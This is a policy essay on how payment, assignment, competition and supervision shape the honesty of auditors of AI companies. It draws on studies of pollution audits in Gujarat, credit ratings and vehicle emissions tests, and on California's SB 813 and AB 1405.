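In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore cannot be explained by better auditors joining the new system. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones might achieve less than changing the terms on which all auditors work.

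Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It seldom issued a closure warning or had a plant's electricity cut off for exceeding a limit by less than half, but it usually did so for readings above ten times the limit. The researchers tentatively estimate the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

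#### Which parts of the package mattered

The new system introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together at every plant, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and still made up their readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have brought in clients even with back-checks. And random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had been too low to pay for the measurements.

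The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year later. Reported pollution at the assigned plants had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers introduced it for every assigned auditor at once, so something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks had an effect, since audit firms that had recently received one became more accurate at plants that still chose their own auditor.

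Back-checking suits some AI audits better than others. Two engineers who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar readings, so a large gap in one direction is suspicious. But two competent auditors could honestly disagree about whether Fernhill's risk assessment is adequate, so it would be hard to tell leniency from judgement. New York's bias audits would be much easier to back-check, using the employer's original logs. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

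### Bond ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds for its ratings. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers. During those four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different parties.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bond. After S&P also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's did not change its arrangement that year, so a general improvement in bonds is unlikely to explain the rise. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to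 please the issuer, namely those with higher expected fees or weaker credit. They estimated the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974.

However, the higher ratings may still be accurate. Jiang and colleagues compared two agencies' ratings but had nothing like Gujarat's back-checks to show which was right, so S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. *The impact of issuer pay on corporate bond rating properties* compares ratings with what later happened to the companies. It finds that higher ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits, and that these agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after the switch to issuer pay. The suggested reason is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more confidential information.

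Both findings could be true if better information improved ratings on average while the most valuable clients received favours. Information matters for AI audits too, because Fernhill might be more open with an auditor it trusts. But a law can require Fernhill to open its records to an auditor it didn't choose.

### Inspections of factories abroad

Multinational companies often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid wages and unsafe buildings. Sometimes the buyer pays for the audit and sometimes the factory does. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied both arrangements in 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. They compared audits of the same factory, so the results can't be explained by permanently better factories being more likely to pay for their own audits.

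Auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, about 5.9 instead of 6.5. They recorded 4 per cent fewer when the team included someone who had audited that factory before. Teams recorded 0.14 more violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had completed, so four courses made about as much difference as who paid.

The payment effect is small compared with the change in Gujarat. One plausible reason is that buyers nearly always decided which factories needed an audit and who would pay for it, so a lenient auditor risked displeasing the buyer even when the factory paid. If so, stopping auditees from choosing their auditors could matter more than stopping them from paying. But the two studies measured different things. Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they could count the violations auditors recorded but not those the auditors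 missed.

A more independent auditor has less reason to cover up for a company but may find it easier to cut corners to save money. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, calls the first problem shilling and the second shirking. In one chapter, Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel found that a clothing brand's own employees recorded more violations at its suppliers than outside auditors did. The outside auditors did better in markets where the brand also used its own auditors, and when the brand rotated audit firms.

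A large employer that buys Fernhill's software could do something similar by sending its own specialists to repeat part of an audit. This would work better for faults that hurt the employer, such as poor predictions of job performance, than for unfairness to applicants.

### The case for letting auditees choose

Defenders of having auditees pay their auditors can argue that an auditor with enough to lose should stay honest. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes critics of issuer payment as arguing that it distorts credit ratings to the extent that neither lost reputation nor regulatory penalties deter the agencies.

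Suppose Fernhill's auditor has 20 other clients, each worth $1.8 million in future fees. If they would all leave after one exposed false pass, the auditor would lose $36 million before any fine, which is enough to keep it honest even if a false pass has only a 5 per cent chance of being detected. An auditor with five other clients would lose only $9 million. This argument favours large, established auditors. Duflo and colleagues agree that a concentrated market gives better incentives, but add that recent American history suggests even very concentrated markets need regulatory oversight.

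Clients will leave a discredited auditor only if its reports are no longer useful to them. A company that wants to persuade sceptical customers needs an auditor they believe, but one that only needs a document for a regulator may be happy with an auditor known to be lenient. Gujarat had some clients of each kind. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence there that more accurate auditors could charge more, though false reports remained common.

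*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* defends ratings along these lines, using a model in which ratings are useful whoever pays because agencies protect their reputations. It argues that regulators' reliance on ratings has probably distorted them more than who pays for them. If a bank may hold less capital against highly rated bonds, it benefits from a high rating even if it doubts the rating is right. A liability benefit for audited AI companies could have the same effect, because a pass would help in court even if no customer trusted it.

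An auditor's reputation also depends on whether its errors come to light. A company that defaults on its bonds exposes a bad rating, but applicants rejected by biased software rarely find out that the software was biased. Catastrophic failures of frontier models would be obvious, but they may be so rare that an auditor could do poor work for years before one happened.

Professional rules can provide some of the discipline that reputation does not. Short and Toffel, in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, review research on several kinds of auditor and conclude that auditors tend to be more lenient when the audited firm pays them directly, and when they have known it for a long time, hope to sell it other services, face more competition or have less training. Professional rules can require training and prohibit auditors from selling consulting to the companies they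 audit, without changing who chooses the auditor. Careful auditors have reason to want such rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the White House accord, argues that a credible market protects them from being undercut by auditors who do poor work.

In the competitive market of licensed IVOs that Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* envisages, an IVO caught selling easy passes could also lose its licence, and with it its whole business. The company's board can also help by taking the choice of auditor away from the managers whose work is being audited. Stan reports that the companies in the White House accord have set January dates for their board reviews. But directors also benefit from a favourable report, so having the board choose the auditor mainly guards against managers who hide problems from the directors.

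### Remedies that change the auditor's incentives

The table applies the earlier figures to several arrangements. It leaves out what an auditor saves by skipping work. It also assumes that, under a three-year limit, Fernhill can keep the auditor for at most two years after the first.

| Arrangement | What honesty costs the auditor | Penalty needed at 5% detection | Penalty needed at 30% detection |
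|---|---|---|---|
| Fernhill chooses and pays a $50,000 bonus for a pass | $950,000 | $19 million | $3.2 million |
| Fernhill chooses but may not pay a bonus | $900,000 | $18 million | $3 million |
| Three-year limit, first year | $171,000 | $3.4 million | $570,000 |
| Three-year limit, final year | Nothing | Any | Any |
| Random assignment | Nothing | Any | Any |

#### Bans on fees that depend on the result

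Illinois prohibits fees of this kind. The ban costs little and is hard to object to, but it removes only the auditor's $50,000 bonus and leaves the $900,000 in future fees as an incentive. Applicants still bear most of the harm from a false pass. Fernhill can also reward leniency with, for example, a consulting contract, so the ban needs a limit on other business between Fernhill and the auditor.

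#### Rotation

Limiting how long an auditor may serve a client reduces the fees at stake and brings in a new auditor who may notice what the last one overlooked. Short and colleagues recommend regular changes of audit staff, and mention that every six years California makes companies change the firms that verify their greenhouse gas reports.

Rotation alone did not prevent false reports in Gujarat, which had a three-year limit. A plant that lost one lenient auditor could hire another, and the first could use its reputation for leniency to attract new clients. The table's zero for the final year is therefore too optimistic whenever other companies can see that an auditor is lenient. Auditors may also hope for a job or consulting work with the client after their term ends.

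Rotation has another drawback when auditors need time to learn a client's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, as in financial auditing. This applies strongly to frontier AI companies, where the highest levels of assurance proposed by Brundage and colleagues require years of access. If only three firms can do the work, rotation may also pass the same clients among them, and each firm may hesitate to expose a rival's mistakes if that rival will soon review its reports. Keeping the firm but rotating its staff preserves more knowledge, though the firm still wants to keep the client.

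#### Random assignment

With random assignment, Fernhill cannot use next year's contract to punish an honest auditor or reward a lenient one, but the auditor is still tempted to skip work. If an assigned auditor can save $60,000 by copying last year's report, the penalty must exceed $1.2 million if the chance of detection is 5 per cent, or $200,000 if it is 30 per cent. Random assignment therefore needs back-checks too, though it makes the necessary penalties much more realistic.

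Assigning auditors also leaves the auditee more exposed to an auditor's mistakes. If an incompetent auditor wrongly fails Fernhill, Fernhill cannot hire another, so it needs a way to appeal. The fee has to be fixed in advance, because an assigned auditor who could set its own price might charge almost as much as a pass is worth to the auditee. And since good auditors get no more work than bad ones, they don't have much reason to develop better methods. The assigning body could give them one by offering more audits or higher fees to auditors whose work holds up in back-checks, as Gujarat did with its bonus.

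Whoever assigns the auditors now has a potential conflict of interest. An official could steer a lenient auditor towards a favoured company, so the lottery should be open to inspection. In a market with three qualified auditors, even a fair lottery would give a frontier company the same auditor as last time in a third of cases. Random assignment looks more practical for hiring software, where there are many companies to audit and the tests are fairly standard.

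#### A central fund or clearinghouse

Assigning auditors by lottery requires someone to collect the money and run the draw. The Federation of American Scientists memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would set minimum standards for auditors, approve those that meet them, finance audits from industry fees and assign auditors to companies. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and they want Congress to make sure that agencies can still oversee private auditors.

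The plan is close to Gujarat's combination of assignment and central payment. Its weakest point is that the fees would be voluntary. If five developers each paid $2 million a year into the fund, no auditor would depend on any one of them, but a developer unhappy with its results could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the clearinghouse's budget. Careless companies might never join. A compulsory levy would remove the threat of withdrawal, although the industry could still lobby Congress to reduce the levy.

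A federal clearinghouse would also be exposed to the partisan pressure that worries its proponents. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* instead suggests an independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society. This would ease the antitrust concerns that can arise when competitors pool money. The fund would have to define who qualifies as an assessor, for example by requiring good security and experience in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). But a non-profit can depend on its donors just as an auditor depends on its clients, and it could not compel a developer to open its records.

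Neither kind of fund loses money when an auditor makes a mistake. Unless the law requires the auditor or the fund to compensate the people harmed by a false pass, those people bear the loss, as they do when Fernhill hires the auditor itself.

#### Compulsory insurance

*Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that most proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs) let developers choose and pay the body that certifies them. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital when they judge how dangerous a developer is. Because the insurance would be mandatory, the riskiest developers could not opt out.

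Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million, and poor safeguards raise the yearly chance of a full claim from one in 1,000 to five in 1,000. The expected cost of claims rises from $500,000 to $2.5 million a year. If the insurer mistakes a careless developer for a careful one and sets the premium at the lower figure, it loses an average of $2 million a year. The developer can still shop around for an insurer, but an insurer that wins customers by ignoring danger has to pay the resulting claims. Its inspectors therefore work for a company that wants to know about problems, as the clothing brand's own auditors did.

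The policy limit weakens this incentive for the worst disasters. If a disaster causes $50 billion in damage, the insurer pays 1 per cent of it, and the rest falls on the developer, the victims and perhaps taxpayers. The insurer has little financial reason to care whether the damage is $1 billion or $50 billion. Because such disasters are rare, the insurer can also collect premiums and pay its managers bonuses for years before a bad judgement costs it anything. A government could require much higher limits, but insurers might then refuse to sell the cover.

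Relying on insurers also creates new conflicts of interest. An insurer wants its clients to avoid claims, but they can do that by defending lawsuits harder as well as by behaving better. The insurer also has little reason to publish an inspection report that could help someone sue. Compulsory insurance is hard to combine with generous liability benefits. If a certificate gave Fernhill complete immunity, an insurer would have nothing to pay and no reason to inspect the software. As with voluntary policies, harm to applicants who never sue would cost the insurer nothing.

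Insurance therefore seems most useful for harms that victims can identify and prove, up to a sum that an insurer can afford. For unfair hiring software, there is better evidence for assigning auditors at random, with a compulsory levy and back-checks. A city could test this cheaply by assigning auditors to half of the employers that need a bias audit, letting the other half choose their own, and recomputing a sample of results from both groups.

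## Competition between auditors: better methods or easier passes

Random assignment removes an auditor's reason to please Fernhill, but it also removes much of the reward for inventing a better test. Supporters of competition want to keep that reward. When auditors have to win clients, one that learns to find the same faults in half the time can charge less and grow, but so can one that skips half the work.

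### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark have the most detailed plan for making this competition serve the public. In their regulatory market, governments set the goals, and businesses that build or use AI must hire a licensed private regulator, but can choose which one and switch later. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer of these regulators.

A private regulator would have more power than an ordinary auditor. It could write rules for its clients, monitor them and, with the government's permission, fine them. Hadfield and Clark mainly hope that it would invent new technology for overseeing AI, which they think governments are badly placed to do.

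| | Outcome the government sets | What a private regulator might do | How the government checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Limits on accidents and congestion | Search the cars' data for risky behaviour | Compare accident rates among different regulators' clients |
| Banks | Enough access to credit; traceable transactions | Require techniques that protect customers' data | Look for money laundering in random samples of transactions |
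| Drones that recognise faces | Security against malicious users; similar accuracy for all groups | Require security features, test accuracy by group, let the public report misuse | Try to break into the system |

The bank example shows how easily the steps can be mismatched. Protecting customers' data does not widen access to credit, and searching for money laundering does not measure whether a bank does either. A real licence would need a separate check for each goal.

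Hadfield and Clark expect licensed regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they achieve the public goals, because a regulator that misses them would lose its licence. That threat works only for goals the government can measure. Even then, a licence guarantees only a minimum. Suppose the government allows up to two serious accidents per ten million miles. One regulator's clients have one accident, another's have two, and the second regulator charges half as much. Both keep their licences, and the second probably gets most of the business. Competition on price would tend to lower quality to the minimum, so the government has to set that minimum carefully.

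Their most detailed example is testing whether frontier models could help terrorists make biological weapons. The government would announce when it expected to license testing companies and when developers would have to hire one. A group of experts would judge applicants against a general principle, such as that their tests must justify high confidence that a model does not make such weapons easier to produce. The experts would re-examine licensed companies often at first, and might replace the principle with more specific requirements as they learned. But unlike car crashes, which the government can count, a dangerous ability that a tester overlooks may never be discovered. The experts would therefore have to judge the tester's methods instead of its results, which makes it harder to stop testers from competing by being less thorough.

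The plan could also work across borders. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition. Regulators 1 to 3 check whether the training data represents all groups, 4 to 6 run statistical tests on the system in use, and 7 asks a jury to judge its fairness. Country A licenses all seven, B rejects the jury, and C rejects the three that check only training data. A company that hires regulator 1 can sell in A and B, while one that hires regulator 4 can sell in all three. The company deals with one regulator instead of three governments, and each country keeps its own goals.

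#### Conditions and limits

Hadfield and Clark say that competition works only if each field has several regulators and enough clients to support them. Clients must be able to switch regulators easily, and regulators must face a real threat of losing their licences. Governments might have to cap each regulator's market share and prevent collusion, and they would also need their own money and technical staff.

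The number of clients a regulator has also affects its incentive to report honestly. If ten regulators share 1,000 companies equally, each has 100 clients and loses 1 per cent of them when a strict report drives one away. If three regulators share six frontier developers equally, each has two clients and could lose half of them the same way. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition would be hard to sustain with only two or three developers.

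They also concede that private regulators might help clients cheat. Rivals would have a reason to expose this, but the government would still have to act. They cite two failures of oversight. Credit rating agencies had no formal government supervision before the 2008 financial crisis, and the US aviation regulator's oversight was badly underfunded before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. After a disaster, governments might overcorrect and start dictating methods, which would undermine the private regulators' authority. The plan also does little about criminals who download a model and run it themselves.

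### Paying for catches or paying for vigilance

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model to find out whether good private regulators (called "auditors" in the published 2024 version) would survive in such a market. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players try strategies and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

Each auditor first decides whether to pay for skilled staff and good tools. In the main example, a good auditor catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies and a poor one catches none. Companies see which kind of auditor they have and then choose one of three strategies: always develop AI safely, never do so, or do so only under a good auditor.

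The companies are racing each other. Cutting corners on safety makes development 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60 per cent risk of disaster. By the researchers' formulas, two safe companies earn 49 each and two unsafe ones earn 30 each. But under a poor auditor, a safe company with an unsafe rival earns −1, because it pays for safety and loses the race. A good auditor slows down the companies it catches cutting corners, so a company with an unsafe rival earns more by being safe (39) than by cutting corners (about 25).

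Good auditing is expensive, however. Before any government payment, a poor auditor breaks even and a good one loses 1. The government wants to make up the difference but cannot tell the two apart. It could pay a *bounty* for each unsafe company an auditor catches, or offer a *vigilant incentive*, which pays every auditor but takes the money back if the auditor misses an unsafe company. The table shows what auditors earn under each scheme when the payment is 1.2.

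| Companies' strategy | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, poor auditors do better in every row. Raising the bounty to 3 would let a good auditor earn 0.8 while companies were unsafe. But companies that noticed the good auditor would start to behave, and the auditor would then have nobody to catch and would lose 1. Most of a good auditor's value lies in this deterrence, which the bounty doesn't pay for. Good auditors would therefore give up, and companies would go back to cutting corners.

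Vigilant incentives also pay for deterrence. When companies behave only under a good auditor, being good is the better choice if

g > (r_poor − r_good) / (1 − p²),

where g is the payment, r_poor and r_good are the two auditors' profits without it, and p is the chance that a poor auditor catches an unsafe company. (The square appears to reflect that companies race in pairs, so the auditor has to catch both.) With a profit gap of 1, the payment must exceed 1 if poor auditors catch nobody and 1.33 if they catch half. The first row of the table shows a remaining weakness. If companies are safe whatever the auditor does, a poor auditor earns more, so auditors become lax and unsafe companies eventually return.

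#### What the result depends on

The argument against bounties depends on companies being able to tell how good their auditor is, so that they can behave well only for the good ones. The argument for vigilant incentives depends on the government finding out what auditors missed. If it notices only a share m of the misses, a poor auditor keeps its payment the rest of the time, and being good is more profitable only if m × g > 1, where g is the payment. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to notice more than 83 per cent of the misses. Raising the payment to 5 would lower that threshold to 20 per cent, but the government would be paying every auditor about four times as much.

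In the model, good auditing becomes the norm if it costs no more than poor auditing. Vigilant incentives work less well in a market of 10 AI companies than in one of 50. Making a fifth of the payment a bounty is enough to undo their benefit. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system could act as a hidden bounty if it favours auditors that catch many companies.

They also compare the market with a government regulator that catches unsafe companies equally often. The regulator deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies down when the risks are low enough that society would prefer speed. Private auditors slow companies down less in these cases because they stop investing in good auditing when it is not profitable. This advantage matters much less if careless development mostly harms outsiders.

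The model leaves out what drives competition between auditors, as the researchers acknowledge, and this is a large gap in a test of regulatory markets. It matches companies with auditors instead of letting them choose, and it includes no collusion. It therefore helps show how to pay auditors, but not what happens when an unsafe company can look for a low-quality auditor.

### Emissions tests in New York State

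Car owners can choose who inspects their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million emissions tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State, most of them garages. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price.

Garages could compete by being lenient. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return the next year, and losing a customer could cost a garage far more than the test fee. For example, servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, and about half of what garages charge for such work is typically gross profit.

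Each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the area and the car's model, age and mileage. Since about 7 per cent of cars failed, one more competitor led to passes for roughly one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise have failed. Further competitors had smaller effects, but the pass rate kept rising up to the sixth.

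Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police forces and universities, did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby, which suggests that garages were not just learning tricks from their neighbours. The effect of competition was larger for cars whose results were easier to manipulate, and small for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages. New garages, which needed customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones. Bennett and colleagues had no back-checks, so they inferred leniency from pass rates, but this pattern is hard to explain without leniency.

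Hubbard's earlier research in California, which Bennett and colleagues summarise, also found that drivers tended to return to facilities that had passed them. Hubbard and other researchers estimated that 20 to 50 per cent of cars that should have failed inspection in California, Mexico and New York passed fraudulently. Bribes to individual inspectors were fairly rare, and inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rates of their new employer. This suggests that the problem lay more with the businesses than with dishonest inspectors, so screening the staff of AI audit firms would probably not solve a similar problem.

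In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover inspections of its garages, at least one per facility, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition made garages more lenient even under this supervision. A licence and a yearly inspection may therefore not be enough when clients want an easy pass.

### Credit ratings and Fitch's growth

Competition appears to have made bond ratings worse, even though it should work better there because investors eventually learn which companies default. Moody's and S&P dominated the industry for decades before a third agency, Fitch, won a substantial share. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose, became less correlated with the interest rates investors demanded, and predicted default less well. The fall in predictive power suggests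 that the ratings had become less accurate as well as more generous.

An earlier draft, *Reputation and competition* (2009), argues that concern for reputation helps sustain the quality of ratings when new agencies cannot enter the market freely. More competition can reduce the future profits that make a reputation worth protecting. However, a small group of auditors protected from competition could raise prices and neglect new methods.

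*Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014) reports that Raymond McDaniel, the head of Moody's, suggested in a 2007 memo that competition might penalise quality. The essay quotes a complaint that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", since companies want high ratings and investors do not want downgrades. Moody's would benefit from having fewer rivals, but it was awkward for a rating agency to admit that quality might be penalised.

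Researchers still disagree about how competition affects ratings. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway, so its growth may not have caused the changes. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined whether competition inflates ratings or agencies resist it to protect their reputations. Results for government debt are mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a fourth agency, gained share. DBRS itself seemed fairly lenient. Increased pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

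### Shopping for the best opinion

Competition between auditors can let a company publish a misleading result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors each use a different sample of applicants to measure how often Fernhill's software recommends women compared with men. They find ratios of 0.74, 0.78 and 0.83. The average is 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold, but Fernhill publishes only the 0.83. This is called rating shopping, or audit shopping in accounting.

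The next table shows how quickly the problem grows when half of all products are good, each audit passes 95 per cent of good products and 20 per cent of bad ones, auditors' errors are independent, and companies publish a pass if they get one.

| Opinions obtained | Chance that a bad product gets at least one pass | Share of products with a pass that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 83% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
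| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |

If an audit costs $30,000, five opinions cost $150,000, which a company might pay for a large contract. Shopping for a pass works less well if auditors use the same data and method, because they then tend to make the same mistakes. Regulatory markets are supposed to encourage different methods, which makes shopping easier. For example, a company that would fail a statistical test of its facial recognition might pass a check of its training data, and Hadfield and Clark's country A would accept either.

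A public register could stop companies from hiding bad results, but only if they had to register each audit before learning its result. Even then, Fernhill could describe its software informally to several auditors and hire the one that sounded most lenient. To prevent this, a supervisor would have to treat an informal opinion as part of an audit, or forbid auditors to give one before registration.

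### Cheap and fast: the allegations against Delve

In security auditing, companies also compete openly on price and speed. Delve, a start-up that investors valued at $300 million, sold software to help customers quickly obtain SOC 2 reports, which cover data protection, and other certificates.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the compliance company Delve of selling fake compliance. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer alleged that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. The accusation draws on leaked draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* describes an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports, some of which allegedly contained the auditor's conclusions in advance. It also says customers paid $6,000 to $15,000 for a package of several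 certificates, far less than traditional auditors charge. Captain Compliance is itself a vendor in this field.

Delve disputes the allegations and says the reports look alike because they use standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Several customers, including the AI coding company Lovable, announced they were moving to competitors. The allegations remain unproven. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accountant and commentator Oliver found them specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them.

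A low price or similar wording doesn't prove fraud, because software can collect evidence more cheaply than people, and honest audits of similar companies may read much alike. But a customer looking at a $10,000 report cannot easily tell whether the auditor had better tools or did less work. Many customers may not want to know, if all they need is a document that satisfies a buyer. IANS warns, however, that companies relying on flawed certificates may face legal liability themselves.

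DeepDelver also alleges that Delve switched audit firms whenever too many people complained about one. If this is true, reputation offered little protection, because Delve, which arranged the audits, could keep selling them under new auditors' names. Lists of approved auditors would have to include such intermediaries too, or at least show who arranged each audit.

### When competition rewards better methods

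Competition to find faults can work well, as it does in bug bounties, where companies pay outside researchers for valid reports of security weaknesses in their products. Bova and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes consistently find weaknesses for about the cost of employing a few more engineers. Unlike a car owner at an emissions test, the company wants to hear about the fault, and it can check whether a report is correct. It also usually avoids punishment for what the researchers find. The risk from bounties in the model would apply if a government began to penalise companies on the basis of these reports.

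A lax auditor loses business to an accurate one if

q × P > S + V,

where q and P are again the chance that somebody detects a false pass and the penalty for it, S is the money the lax auditor saves by doing less work, and V is what an easier pass is worth to the client. In an earlier example, a thorough audit of Fernhill's software cost $100,000 and a lax one $30,000. Suppose a new automated method is as accurate as the thorough audit and costs $60,000. If Fernhill did not care about the result, the expected penalty q × P would need to exceed only the $30,000 difference between the lax and automated audits. The inventor of the automated method would then win the business from both competitors.

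But if a lax audit also spares Fernhill the $150,000 repair, the expected penalty has to exceed $180,000. Without such a penalty, Fernhill will choose the lax auditor over the one that invented the better method, and competition will drive that method out of the market.

If an employer considering the software chooses and pays the auditor, and would lose $40,000 if a lax audit missed the fault, V is −$40,000. The employer then prefers the automated audit even if nobody punishes lax auditors. But it must know which auditor is accurate, for instance because a supervisor publishes the results of back-checks, or it will probably buy the $30,000 audit. The employer also would not lose the $40,000 if the fault harmed only rejected applicants.

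A competitive audit market looks more promising to try with hiring software than with frontier AI, because there are many companies to audit and a supervisor can easily recheck the results. Random assignment suits hiring software for the same reasons. More competitors would give frontier developers more choice of auditor without making the auditors' mistakes easier to see.

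## Approving, inspecting and punishing auditors

Someone has to run back-checks and public registers. Competition also requires a supervisor, because an employer cannot otherwise tell an accurate auditor from a cheap one. The supervisor has to decide who may work as an auditor, keep auditors independent of their clients, check finished audits, hear complaints and remove auditors who do bad work. Lawmakers and standards bodies have written far more rules about who may audit than about checking finished audits, although there is fairly good evidence from financial auditing that such checks improve quality.

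### Who may work as an auditor

Certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can apply for approval from a national body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), NABCB in India or ANAB in the United States. These bodies assess certifiers against a general standard for certification firms and against ISO/IEC 42006, which has set additional requirements for AI since July 2025. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* both list ISO/IEC 42006 among the standards the two bodies apply.

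NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for applicants, reproduces the requirements for auditors. An auditor needs a university-level education or its equivalent, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of AI-related work, and 24 hours of audit training. Auditors must also have recently audited other management systems. A team leader must have taken part in three audits, supervised by someone who has already conducted three under ISO/IEC 42001. Few people could meet that condition when the standard was new, so three information security audits count instead until the end of 2027.

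One year of AI work is a modest requirement. Someone with that background could check whether Fernhill tests every release, but might not notice that the test misses most biased releases. The standard addresses this by requiring the team as a whole to understand machine learning and bias, and to be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. But the standard lets each certifier define how deep this knowledge has to be.

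The approving body also watches auditors at work. In September 2025, UKAS was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to approval and twelve more had applied. The trade body BMTA reported in *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) that BSI was the first to be approved. Certifiers can still sell certificates without this approval, so an employer that receives a certificate from Fernhill should look up who issued it.

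#### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets auditors apply to become IVOs. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the tests they plan to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employ enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the auditee's control. It must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts.

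The scheme is voluntary, so no developer has to hire an IVO and an auditor can work without becoming one. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft provided for a commission and an "advanced safety standard" that would recognise systems well above the minimum. The final law has neither, so buyers will not automatically learn from an IVO's report which of two acceptable systems is better.

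AB 1405 is compulsory but much easier to satisfy. Its final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with California law, so the term probably excludes a certificate that Fernhill buys only to please customers.

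To register, an auditor must name the laws it audits under and any certificates it holds, and submit its standard procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The state publishes this information but does not examine the auditor. Registered auditors must use teams with the necessary skills, but the agency may not find out that a team lacked them until something has gone wrong.

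| Form of approval | Needed to sell audits? | Main entry test | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | No | Experience, training and observed audits | The certifier can still sell certificates, without the national body's backing |
| IVO status under SB 813 | No | Expertise, methods and independence | The auditor can still work, but not as an IVO |
| Registration under AB 1405 | Yes, for covered audits from 2029 | Disclosure of methods and standards | The auditor must stop selling covered audits |

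California's SB 813 could set a demanding standard but provides no way to remove a bad auditor from the market, while AB 1405 admits nearly anyone but allows the state to remove them.

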